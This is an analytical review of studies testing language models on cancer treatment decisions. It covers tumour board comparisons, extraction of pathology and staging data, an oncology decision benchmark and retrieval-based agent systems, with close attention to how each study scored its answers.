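Two features of the study make the decision easier or harder than it is in practice. The prompt left out other illnesses, which often determine whether a patient can tolerate chemotherapy. Every patient also had a doctor who thought the test worth ordering, so probably few had an obvious answer. GPT-4o endorsed the test for all 844 patients, which shows very little under these conditions.

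### Lung cancer: when outsiders grade the board too

Buonaiuto and colleagues measured the advice against the doctors' decision. In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (Vrdoljak, 2026), outside experts graded the doctors as well. The study covered 100 consecutive lung cancer cases at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia. For the first 50, the tumour board did not know that anyone would compare its decisions with a model's, and for the other 50 it did. GPT-5-Thinking and the Chinese model DeepSeek (v3-r1) received the actual documents for each meeting, minus the board's conclusion, and had one attempt per case. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals then graded the board's decisions and the models' answers from 1 to 5, without labels showing which was which.

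| Mean grade out of 5 | Board unaware | Board aware |
|---|---|---|
| Board, overall | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, average of three areas | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, treatment only | 4.82 | 4.46 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, overall usefulness | 4.82 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek, average of three areas | 4.56 | 4.54 |
| DeepSeek, treatment only | 4.18 | 4.20 |
| DeepSeek, overall usefulness | 4.18 | 4.16 |

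Vrdoljak's main result is that GPT-5-Thinking outscored the board by 0.76 points in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, both statistically significant differences. But the comparison is uneven, because the model's score averages its grades for further scans, further laboratory work and treatment, whereas the board received one grade for its whole decision. The nearest equivalent for the models is overall usefulness, which also covered completeness and agreement with guidelines. On that measure, GPT-5-Thinking leads by 0.68 points in the first phase but only 0.16 in the second, where the confidence intervals overlap. DeepSeek's first-phase lead shrinks from 0.41 points to 0.04, and it scores below the board in the second phase.

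The models' grades also cluster near the top of the scale, a ceiling effect that also appeared in the ratings of board summaries in the test by Goldberg and colleagues. The two graders often disagreed about the board's work. Before they discussed their differences and settled on joint grades, they had given the board the same grade in only 30.7% of cases, and their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.17. Their average grades for the board were 4.26 and 3.30, a wider gap than the one between GPT-5-Thinking and the board, although the interval printed beside the 3.30 does not fit it, which may indicate a misprint.

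Removing the labels could not hide the source either. The models were prompted to answer as a board-certified oncologist, with a case summary, diagnostics, treatment, points for discussion and references to guidelines. GPT-5-Thinking's answers ran to about 1,400 tokens, or roughly a thousand words. A board's note records a decision for colleagues who know the patient, so a line or two may be enough. If the board rejected an operation because the patient's lungs were too weak, the note may not mention the operation, and a grader who values completeness could mark that as a gap. When a model suggests an extra scan, neither the model nor the grader has to find a slot for it or send the patient home to wait.

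Vrdoljak acknowledges that "full checklist" answers may score highly on such scales. A fairer test would rewrite the board's decision and the model's in the same format and at the same length before anyone grades them.

A rare answer that could hurt a patient also has little effect on the average grade. GPT-5-Thinking received a 2 or less for treatment or usefulness in 3 of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek in 16. One answer recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a clot in a major vessel, and did not discuss the risk. Others proposed intensive treatment before anyone had confirmed that the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Vrdoljak analysed only the models' low grades, so we don't know whether the board made fewer mistakes of this kind, which would matter more to patients than half a point on the average grade.

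The study has limited bearing on adjuvant treatment because only 22 patients had confirmed stage I to III disease, for which surgery with curative intent is usually possible. Another 40 had stage IV disease, and 38 were still having staging tests.

### Six more studies, several ways of scoring

Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, tested advice for 30 patients who had just had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), published on ASCO AI in Oncology, a news site of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, describes a test on 35 invented patients after surgery for cancer of the lining of the womb. Dehdab, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology meets Generative AI*,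 used 99 cases of gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer that starts in the wall of the gut.

Babic, Umihanic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, studied 151 patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. They also quote results from *Stage II colon cancer*, by Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025), which covers a disease where chemotherapy after surgery brings only a small gain. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, a study from Aachen, covers patients with liver and bile duct cancer at the start of their treatment.

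| Cancer | Cases | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas, stomach, bowel | 30 | German guideline | GPT-5.4 Thinking fully concordant in 70%; board also 70% |
| Endometrial | 35 (invented) | Experts' answer, from European guideline | Fully concordant: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 65.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.6%, GPT-5.3 Instant 2.9% |
| Gastrointestinal stromal tumour | 99 | Board, points in five areas | Mean score out of 1: ChatGPT-5 0.90, Qwen3 0.88. Full marks: 52.5% and 48.5% |
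| Melanoma | 151 | Experts' rating of agreement with board | Rated as disagreement: ChatGPT-4o 5.6%, ChatGPT-5 Thinking 6.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 20.7% |
| Stage II colon | 179 | Board | ChatGPT-5 agreed in 70.4%, or 91.1% on treatment versus observation |
| Bile duct | 50 | Board | GPT-5.4 agreed in 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 56% |
| Liver (hepatocellular) | 50 | Board | GPT-5.4 agreed in 66%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38% |

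Much of the spread in results comes from how the answers are scored. In stage II colon cancer, the same answers score 70% or 91%, depending on whether the details of treatment count. In stromal tumours, ChatGPT-5 had a mean score of 0.90 for agreement with the board, even though nearly half of its answers differed from the board's plan in at least one respect.

Only one of GPT-5.3 Instant's 35 answers on endometrial cancer was fully concordant, but full concordance required the right stage and risk group as well as the right treatment. An answer with the right treatment and a flawed stage scored 1 out of 2, and the model's median score was 1, so at least 18 of its 35 treatment recommendations must have been right. This is still a bad result, because the assessors found a major safety issue in 48.6% of its answers, compared with 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

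Differences between models are also real, but they do not follow a simple ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the Aachen board less often than GPT-5.4, mainly because it recommended more tests. It recommended further diagnostics for 22 of the 50 patients with bile duct cancer, while the board did so for 3. Scored against the board, 19 of those recommendations are errors. However, 19 of the 50 patients had no tissue diagnosis, so some of the recommendations may have been reasonable, even if they were unhelpful to a surgeon who was ready to operate. The Aachen researchers also entered all the cases in one continuous chat per model, so earlier cases could have influenced the advice for later ones.

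The melanoma sample is a poor test of adjuvant advice, although it is the second largest in the table. The board recommended surgery with adjuvant therapy for only 5 of the 151 patients, and surgery alone for 102. Babic and colleagues note that nearly half the patients had only one realistic option, which made agreement easier.

Krollmann and colleagues' test comes closest to the adjuvant decision that boards face. They gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the relevant guidelines, ran each case in three separate sessions on different days and took the majority answer. That answer matched the guideline for all ten patients with stage I disease and for five of the ten with stage II, where the guideline often leaves doctors a choice. Of the 90 individual answers, 14 were major departures from the guideline: six recommended too much treatment, six recommended too little and two made no definite recommendation.

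A doctor who asks only once gets a single answer rather than a majority vote. Krollmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with European and American guidelines, and all three sessions agreed in only 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline. GPT-4 in Siena was far more consistent, but its task was only a yes-or-no decision on radiotherapy, and two answers can differ in many more places in a full treatment plan.

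### Do models fail on the same difficult cases?

Krollmann and colleagues believe that disagreement largely marks out hard cases, which would tell a reviewing doctor where to look. The model and the board each followed the guideline in 21 of 30 cases, and both followed it in 17. If the model's departures from the guideline were unrelated to the board's, the expected number of cases in which both followed it would be 21 × 21 / 30, or 14.7. The higher observed number fits their view, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

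The stromal tumour results suggest the opposite. ChatGPT-5 earned full marks in 52 cases and Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 48, but both did so in only 23. If the two models' results were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 52 × 48 / 99, or about 25. So neither model was more likely to lose marks on the cases where the other had. This is a problem for a reviewer who hopes to save time by checking only the complicated patients. It also suggests that a second model could provide a useful warning, since exactly one of the two had full marks in 54 of the 99 cases. Dehdab and colleagues did not test whether doctors could tell which model that was.

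### What counts as the right answer?

Most of these studies score a model by its agreement with a board, but agreement cannot show which of them was right. Suppose a decision has two options, the board is right in 95% of cases and the model in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075), which comes to 81.5% of cases. They would agree equally often if the model were right in 95% of cases and the board in 85%.

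Boards differ from one another and from the guidelines. Dehdab and colleagues point out that a board's decision also reflects local expertise, the patient's wishes and what the hospital can provide, so a model that disagrees with the board has not necessarily failed. They rightly add that agreement does not prove good reasoning.

One remedy is to have a third party judge the disagreements. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study in which the AI and the board agreed fully on 54.7% of the main clinical questions, partially on 33% and not at all on 12.3%. Where they agreed partially, the AI's advice was judged preferable more often than the board's. This suggests that departures from the board's advice are not always errors, though long, tidy answers may have had an advantage here too.

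When experts grade the advice, the results depend on the experts' own judgement. The two graders in the lung study barely agreed on the quality of the board's decisions, while the two who scored the stromal tumour cases reached a weighted kappa of 0.978, probably because their tasks differed. In the stromal tumour study, the reviewers used a fixed points scheme to check each answer against a documented decision, which takes little judgement. In the lung study, they had to say how good a plan was, and competent oncologists can differ on that. High agreement between raters therefore does not mean that the standard itself is sound.

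Graders' marks also depend on where they work. Babic and colleagues found that oncologists from centres with limited access to immunotherapy tended to give lower marks for applicability to answers that recommended it, because they were judging whether the advice would work where they practised. The same answer would deserve a higher mark in a richer hospital that could offer the treatment.

Scoring against a guideline avoids some of this, but it counts justified exceptions as errors. The board in Krollmann and colleagues' study departed from the guideline for 9 of 30 patients and, as in Siena, may have had good reasons for some of those departures. The data listed other illnesses for only 9 of the 30 patients, so the summary given to the model would often have left out the board's reason for holding back.

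The right answer is clearer for invented patients, because the experts who write the case also decide the answer. But such cases contain little of the confusion of a real record, and the answer may reflect the habits of the two people who wrote it. The endometrial study used invented patients, so its results are useful for comparing models with one another but are a poor guide to how often any of them would be right on a ward.

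### The facts arrive already sorted

In almost all these studies, clinicians had done part of the work before the model received the case. For each breast cancer patient, GPT-4o received a short list of findings chosen for their relevance to the decision. Krollmann and colleagues wrote structured summaries and excluded patients with incomplete documentation. Dehdab and colleagues used the letters doctors had written to register patients for the board, but left out cases that lacked key information. A doctor who writes "complete removal, fit for chemotherapy" has already read the pathology report, examined the patient and made two judgments that affect the model's answer.

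The lung study used the documents closest to raw patient records. They contained verbatim radiology and pathology reports, some incomplete or out of order. But doctors had already assembled the documents for a meeting, at an average of about 1,100 tokens per patient, and the study included only cases with complete clinical documentation. Like the other studies, it tested the last step of the decision, not the search through years of notes that comes before it.

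Dehdab and colleagues' results suggest what happens when less of the sorting has been done. Both models scored lowest on recommending further diagnostic work, at 0.78 and 0.73 out of 1, against about 0.9 or more in each of the other areas. To recommend a scan sensibly, a model needs to be told which scans the patient has had and whether they were good enough, which referral letters often leave out.

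### Did patients do better?

Survival seems a natural way to settle the argument over reference standards. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, which covered 13,614 patients from a Korean registry who were diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020 and treated for it. They asked ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 to choose one treatment for each patient, based on the registry data and the guidelines of the time. The choice matched the treatment the patient received in 27% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. They then compared the survival of patients whose treatment matched the model's choice with that of patients whose treatment did not.

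Among patients with early disease, those whose treatment matched ChatGPT 4o's advice died at a rate 26% lower than the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Among patients with advanced disease, those whose treatment matched the advice died at a rate 65% higher. The pattern was the same for the other two models.

These results do not show that the advice helps patients with early disease or harms those with advanced disease, because no patient was treated on a model's advice and doctors did not assign treatments at random. In advanced disease the models mostly proposed drugs or supportive care. Doctors often gave liver-directed treatment instead, and tended to give it to patients with healthier livers and less spread. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of patients whose treatment matched the advice and 23.7% of those whose treatment did not, so the matched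 group would have fared worse under almost any treatment. Adjusting for the recorded differences reduced the matched group's excess death rate from 127% to 65%. The registry held no detailed imaging, and differences that imaging would have shown could account for some or all of the rest. In early disease the same bias makes the advice look better, because the patients who received the recommended operation were the ones fit enough to have it.

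The Aachen study reported outcomes for four people with bile duct cancer for whom the board recommended surgery, while ChatGPT advised against operating or suggested more tests first. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two of them, giving them a chance of cure, and both were alive at the last report. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the cancer, and both patients have since died. Four patients are too few to show whether the board's approach or ChatGPT's is better.

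Both studies concern the first treatment for a cancer. For adjuvant treatment, neither Buonaiuto's team nor Krollmann's followed patients to see whether the cancer returned, and the endometrial patients were fictional. A direct trial would be very hard to run. After the Oncotype test, GPT-4o and the Naples doctors disagreed about 7% of patients. Suppose the doctors were always right and each wrong choice raised the risk of recurrence by three percentage points. Following GPT-4o would then raise the overall risk by 0.07 × 3, or 0.21 points, about two extra recurrences per 1,000 patients. If 10% of patients relapse anyway, a trial would need more than 300,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. Researchers would learn more from closely studying the patients on whom doctors and the model disagree.

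### The tested models are already old

Every model in this section is at least one generation behind those in use in December 2026. The newest are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer generations since. Buonaiuto and colleagues first presented their work in December 2024 and published it in March 2026, by which time GPT-4o was well out of date. The lung study took six months just to get from submission to publication.

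Some researchers also used weaker models or settings than they had available. Two of the three models in the endometrial study, GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are built for speed, and the Aachen researchers left the reasoning features switched off. Their weaker results may be a poor guide to what the strongest model of that spring could have done.

Newer models will probably give better advice, but the usual measures may not show it. Babic and colleagues tested two generations of ChatGPT on the same melanoma patients. The mean rating for agreement with the board was 3.30 out of 4 for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 3.26 for ChatGPT-4o, and the newer model had slightly more poor ratings. It did clearly better on coverage and adherence to guidelines. Agreement with a board cannot rise much once a model is about as good as another specialist. Even the specialist in Siena did not match the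 board every time, and a model that gave flawless advice would still score lower wherever the board had made a mistake or a defensible exception. Counting dangerous recommendations, including any made by the board, would show improvements that agreement rates miss.

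## How do models misread a patient's record or miss that information is lacking?

In most studies so far, a doctor summarized the record for the model. To save that work, a hospital has to let the model read the record itself. The model can then lose a fact when it takes findings from the pathology and radiology reports, combines them into a stage, works out which treatments the patient has had and in what order, or resolves conflicts between documents.

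### Findings in the pathology report

In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, Mallick and Roy (2026) tested four models on 1,113 reports from patients who had surgery for mouth cancer at a Kolkata hospital. Each model filled in 25 fields per report, including tumour size, lymph nodes and margins (the edges of the removed tissue). GLM-5.3-flash ran on a cloud service, while the other three are small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. Tev1 and Nimble are decision models, a type that first appeared in September 2026. They pick from a list of options instead of writing text.

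| Model | Fields correct | Reports with all 25 fields correct | Involved margins found, of 33 | Reports with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 98.6% | 73.3% | 31 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.8% | 5.7% | 23 | 66 |
| Tev1 4B | 91.7% | 10.0% | 16 | 91 |
| Nimble 9B | 86.2% | 1.8% | 25 | 112 |

An accuracy of 98.6% per field still leaves at least one error in about one report in four. If errors fell at random across the 25 fields, 70% of reports (0.986²⁵) would have none, close to the observed 73.3%. For Qwen3.5, the same calculation gives 12%, but only 5.7% of its reports were free of errors. Its errors were less random. In 60% of reports, it made a mistake in the same field, which records a pattern of tumour growth that most reports do not mention.

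Missing an involved margin, where tumour cells reach the cut edge, matters far more than some other errors. After mouth cancer surgery, an involved margin is a strong reason to give radiotherapy, usually with chemotherapy. Qwen3.5 missed 10 of the 33 involved margins and Tev1 missed 17, but these errors barely affect overall accuracy because only 3% of the reports had an involved margin.

In *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, identified margin status with 86% accuracy in 100 bowel cancer reports. A program that always answered "clear" would have scored about the same. Llama recorded a clear margin in 93% of the reports where the reference standard did not.

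Specialised training can reduce such errors. Shao, Khan and colleagues (2026, *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction*) adapted a small Llama model to breast cancer using 10,677 expert-checked reports. The model scored 0.976 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false findings and weights rare and common categories equally.

People also make mistakes when entering patient data. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model's entries from radiation oncology notes differed in 8.6% of cases from the routine data that staff had entered. When researchers reviewed the routine data, they found errors in about 7.5% of it too. Some of the differences counted against the model were therefore probably staff mistakes.

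### From findings to a stage

A cancer's stage combines the extent of the tumour itself (T), its spread to lymph nodes (N) and its spread to distant organs (M). Models handle N and M better than T. In *LLM-powered TNM staging of neuroendocrine tumors from PET/CT reports*, ChatGPT-4o scored 0.99 on both N and M but 0.79 on T. *LLM-powered prostate cancer staging from PSMA-PET/CT reports using PROMISE v2* attributes a similar gap to the wording of the reports. They state a bone metastasis plainly, but a phrase such as "focal suspicion of minimal extracapsular extension" leaves the reader to decide whether the tumour has grown through the capsule.

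Newer models can stage some cancers well, but not all. *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* found that ChatGPT 5 staged six common cancers more accurately than junior radiologists did. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer behind the nose that doctors treat mainly with radiotherapy. Across all models, 48.2% of the staging decisions were wrong. Even GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1, two of the strongest, got 29.4% and 27.9% wrong. The models misjudged which structures the tumour had invaded, counted nonspecific lymph nodes as metastases and misapplied the rules for grouping stages.

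The models made a different kind of error when they had to say which tests a patient needed before treatment. Only 0.3% of the required decisions were wrong, but 33.4% were missing. Models suggested sensible scans and biopsies but left out hepatitis B screening or a dental check. A reviewer can catch a wrong stage by reading the answer closely, but has to know which tests the patient needed to notice that one is missing.

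### One misread marker

*Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* (Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four small models could extract the status of the two hormone receptors and HER2 from 532 breast cancer reports. GPT-4o mini read HER2 correctly in about 80% of reports when given a plain instruction, and in about 96% when told to collect the evidence step by step before answering. It still recognised only 45 of the 53 triple-negative cancers, which have neither hormone receptor and no excess of HER2.

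Suppose a surgeon has removed a 1.8 cm breast cancer from a 54-year-old woman whose lymph nodes are clear. The pathology report gives both hormone receptors as 0% and HER2 as 2+. A HER2 score of 0 or 1+ is negative and 3+ is positive, but 2+ is borderline, so the laboratory runs a second test for extra copies of the HER2 gene. Ten days later, it reports in a one-line addendum that the gene is amplified. Her cancer is therefore HER2-positive, and standard treatment is chemotherapy plus a year of trastuzumab, a drug that blocks HER2.

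A model that misses the addendum and records HER2 as negative will classify her cancer as triple-negative. It will then recommend chemotherapy without trastuzumab, which is reasonable for triple-negative cancer but would undertreat hers. A doctor who checks the advice against the summary will find nothing wrong. If the model made the opposite mistake, a woman whose HER2 gene is not amplified would spend a year on trastuzumab, which can weaken the heart and would benefit her little.

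A test like that of Jain and colleagues would count "equivocal" as a correct reading of the first report, although it does not determine her treatment. The harm from a misreading also depends on the disease. When ChatGPT named the wrong type of glioma in the Geneva study, the recommended treatment was often still acceptable.

### The order of past treatments

Doctors can give the same drugs before an operation, after it or at recurrence, and the next decision differs in each case.

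Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, measured how well GPT-5-mini reconstructs a patient's sequence of treatments. They gave it the treatment histories of 136 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and asked at each change of regimen whether a new line of therapy had begun. It disagreed with clinicians on 56 of 780 changes, or 7.2%.

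GPT-5-mini made errors more often when doctors had not recorded their intention. It was wrong on only 3 of 488 switches to a different class of drug. But it was wrong in 8 of 17 cases where patients repeated a particular two-drug combination, because patients may restart treatment after a planned break or because the disease has returned. It was also wrong on 19 of 68 changes involving a stem-cell transplant, which can be part of the original plan or a response to a relapse. The model's confidence ratings were of little help in identifying errors, since it rated 96% of its answers at 8 or more out of 10.

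Those histories were already in order, and trained staff had helped to extract the regimens and dates. Models make further errors when they read raw notes. In *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025* (2025), models listed Neupogen, which raises the white cell count, and ProHance, a contrast agent for scans, as cancer drugs, despite instructions to leave such items out. Models that reasoned before answering made this mistake less often.

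Long records are also a problem. *Temporal Evidence Allocation For Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval* (2026) points out that years of oncology notes repeat the diagnosis many times but may record a recurrence only once. On the records of 20 patients, a search that spread its reading across time recovered only 54% of the milestones, compared with 39% for a search that did not. The share of events in the wrong order rose from 1% to 8% without explicit rules about which events must come first.

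### When parts of the record conflict

Models can also misread facts in a record that relate to another illness or an earlier plan. In *When AI joins the table*, a test on soft tissue sarcoma, a model wrongly assumed that a patient who had received preoperative treatment had already had surgery, and recommended adjuvant radiotherapy. In another case, it misinterpreted tumour markers that doctors had ordered because of a previous rectal cancer.

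Board members in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* found that one of the two models misinterpreted 3 of 17 patient cases and the other misinterpreted 1. One answer treated samples taken during an endoscopy as an operation that had left tumour behind, which would be a reason for further treatment. In a more alarming example from *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, the board thought lymphoma unlikely in a patient without symptoms and planned follow-up scans, but a model described resistant lymphoma that had newly spread to the brain.

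Ordinary software can easily find some conflicts between answers. Mallick and Roy wrote nine rules that a correct set of answers should not break, for example that a patient without affected lymph nodes cannot have cancer growing out of one. The last column of their table gives the share of reports that broke at least one rule, which ranged from 2% for GLM-5.3-flash to 10% for Nimble. The hospital's own database broke a rule in 23 reports, so GLM-5.3-flash was no less consistent than the human record. But such rules cannot catch a mistake that is consistent with the other answers, such as the woman's misread HER2 result.

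### When the fact is not there

In 532 of the mouth cancer reports, the surgeon had not removed any bone, so the pathologist had none to examine. Tev1 recorded the bone in these reports as "not involved", which wrongly implies that the pathologist had checked it and found no cancer. It gave its answers about bone an average probability of 85%, but only half of them were right.

Larger models also answer questions when the record lacks the information needed. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts missing from the patients' records, so the right response was always that the information was insufficient. The models were more likely to answer anyway when given the full record (9% to 30% of cases) than when given only the last visit (1% to 12%). They invented values more often than they used facts from the wrong visit.

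Letting models answer "insufficient information" does not solve the problem. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct choice from multiple-choice questions and offered that option, but reports that models rarely chose it.

Automated grading can miss these failures. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether a model noticed that the second half of a user's last message had been cut off. A human panel that included the paper's author judged 23 of 50 answers inappropriate. Four language models graded the same answers, and each passed between 10 and 16 of those 23. These three studies cover general medicine, so the rates may differ for cancer records.

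In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) compared records that said only "radiation" with otherwise identical ones that gave its type or site. Adding that detail substantially changed the side effects that seven models listed. However, the prompts allowed only a bulleted list, so the models had no proper way to ask for the missing detail. A hospital would create the same problem if its form required the model to fill in a treatment field.

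### The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of these failures in oncology. Its Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark tested nine models on 2,005 decisions in May 2026.

Of these, 1,586 come from 69 guidelines of the NCCN, a network of American cancer centres. An automated process turned the guidelines' decision paths into questions, and a language model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, did the steps that required interpretation. The other 419 come from published case reports of advanced or recurrent colorectal cancer, and their reference standard is the treatment the patient received.

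A fixed program, not a language model, scored the answers. It first checked whether the model had made the right kind of decision, such as stopping to ask or going ahead. If the model should have asked, the program compared the facts the model requested with a reference list, allowing for synonyms. If the model should have gone ahead, the word overlap between its proposed step and the guideline's step had to meet a threshold of 0.35. The program then marked each answer correct, partial or incorrect and assigned failure labels. The 14 labels include committing to treatment before confirming eligibility, overlooking a decisive missing fact, stopping without need, ignoring a mutation result and confusing adjuvant with palliative treatment.

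Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most guideline items right (37.2%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the fewest (15.8%). For 35.7% of the items, no model was correct.

| What the guideline item tests | Items | Best model's score | No model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding between permitted treatments | 920 | 49.7% | 21.7% |
| Asking for a missing fact | 348 | 24.1% | 47.4% |
| Moving to another section of the guideline | 136 | 14.0% | 77.2% |
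| Finding the right pathway at the start | 110 | 19.1% | 64.5% |
| Asking for evidence to separate two pathways | 69 | 44.8% | 34.8% |

Three further items had only one possible path. A typical missing fact is the RAS or BRAF mutation result in metastatic colorectal cancer, which doctors need before choosing certain targeted drugs. Moving to another section is necessary when, for instance, a patient with breast cancer develops brain metastases.

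GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Zhang, Li and colleagues describe as tuned for decisiveness, committed unsafely in 20.6% and 20.9% of guideline items, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. An upgrade can make this worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for further evidence 155 times, while its successor did so only 4 times and had a lower overall score. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final answer did not adopt it.

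### How far to trust the benchmark

The count of unsafe commitments depends on what counts as a correct answer to more than half the guideline items, and this is unclear. Zhang, Li and colleagues write that the model must select one of the permitted treatments in these 920 items, but their results include the same items among those where it must request more information before acting. Their example is chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer, where the guideline permits two similar combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX. A model that picked CAPOX for a fit patient could be marked down for committing too early, though many oncologists would do the same. A model that didn't choose may also lose marks, since they list hesitation between permitted regimens as a common reason models name the right step without choosing it.

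The seven cautious models went ahead or moved to another pathway in only 5.2% to 9.0% of items. Their low rate of unsafe commitments is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that always asked for more information would never commit unsafely. The fact that they so rarely went ahead or changed pathway also suggests that when they failed to ask for a missing fact, they had often asked for something other than what was on the reference list.

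Word matching can also reject good answers. If the guideline's step is "proceed to adjuvant treatment" and the model writes "give capecitabine for six months", the two share almost no words. Two oncologists reviewed a sample of 225 items and agreed with 93.1% of the program's verdicts that they could assess. They saw both the reference answer and the verdict, and were asked to judge the scoring without questioning the reference answer. Their agreement supports the program's consistency but doesn't measure how many of the rejected answers would have harmed a patient.

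Two other oncologists audited the reference answers for 80 of the 845 items that no model had answered correctly. Both could trace 76 answers to the guideline. Both called 2 answers wrong, and one of them called a third wrong. The automated process evidently produced few outright errors. But the reviewers could also label an answer "arguable", and even when a reference answer is correct, other answers may be correct too.

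The audit barely covers the case reports, which supplied 278 of the 845 items but only 3 of the 80 in the sample. The case reports are the weakest part of the benchmark. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model that recommends the standard regimen can be marked wrong for advice that most oncologists would give. For 66.4% of these items, no model was correct. The best model's published score of 33.8% is probably an average overlap between lists of drugs. It cannot be the share of items the model got right, because that would require about 142 correct answers, and only 141 items were answered correctly by any of the nine models.

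No doctors took the test, either. An oncologist given the same short descriptions and scored by the same program might do much better than 37.2%, or only somewhat better.

### Why the same models get high ratings elsewhere

The graders who rated GPT-5-Thinking highly in Vrdoljak's lung cancer study could give credit for a sensible plan even if they would have chosen another. On the benchmark, an answer is correct only if it gives a particular next step or identifies a particular missing fact. If an answer for the patient with stage III colon cancer recommended CAPOX and explained the risk of numbness, a grader might give it 5 out of 5, but it could count as premature on the benchmark.

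The cases also differ. A tumour board sees mostly common situations, and its members have usually obtained the important results before the meeting. The benchmark samples decision points, many of them rare in practice, from 69 guidelines and deliberately includes cases with missing information. Zhang, Li and colleagues are right that high ratings on complete cases do not show how a model handles incomplete ones. They would need a fairer scoring method and a comparison with humans to support their stronger conclusion, that no model of this generation can make 42% of the clinical decisions in the benchmark.

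In the nasopharyngeal study, GPT-5.1 scored 94.3 out of 100 for treatment decisions but 54.2 for staging, under the same grading system. When the model chose a treatment, the record probably already contained the stage that doctors had assigned. A hospital that asked the model to work out the stage itself before choosing a treatment could not count on the higher score.

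## Do search tools, guideline retrieval and teams of agents remove the errors?

A model that answers from memory may use an old guideline or recall a current one incorrectly. One remedy is retrieval, which means fetching guideline or research text and giving it to the model before it answers. Developers have also built agents, which plan their own searches, and systems in which several agents work on the same case and one of them checks the draft. These additions improve the advice in most tests, but an oncologist who reviewed ten answers from one of the best systems still found 75 errors.

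### How retrieval works

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (2025), Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues describe each step for a system built on GPT-4. They began with about 6,800 medical documents, including American, European and German oncology guidelines. A program cut each document into overlapping passages of 128 to 512 tokens, or roughly 100 to 400 words. A separate embedding model then turned each passage into a list of 3,072 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can search by meaning even when the wording differs.

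When a case comes in, GPT-4 splits the question into up to 12 narrower ones. The system turns each of these into a list of numbers too, and finds the 40 passages with the closest lists. But a close passage may not answer the question. For example, "Which drug is approved for lung cancer?" is close to a passage stating that a certain drug is not approved for it. A third model therefore sorts the 40 passages again by how well they match the question, and the system keeps the best ten. GPT-4 receives these passages with source numbers, writes an answer with a citation at least every two sentences, and then compares the answer with the sources once.

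### How agents choose tools and divide a case

In Ferber and colleagues' system, the guideline search runs every time, but GPT-4 chooses whether to use the other tools. Its instructions briefly describe each tool and list the inputs required. GPT-4 writes a plan, then a request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to GPT-4's input, and GPT-4 then writes another request or moves on to the answer. For one fictional patient, GPT-4 requested measurements of the tumour on two scans from different dates, then used a calculator to find that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14.

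The model writes these requests by predicting text, as it does everything else, so it can fail to look up something it needs. The test cases required 64 uses of a tool, and GPT-4 made 56 of them.

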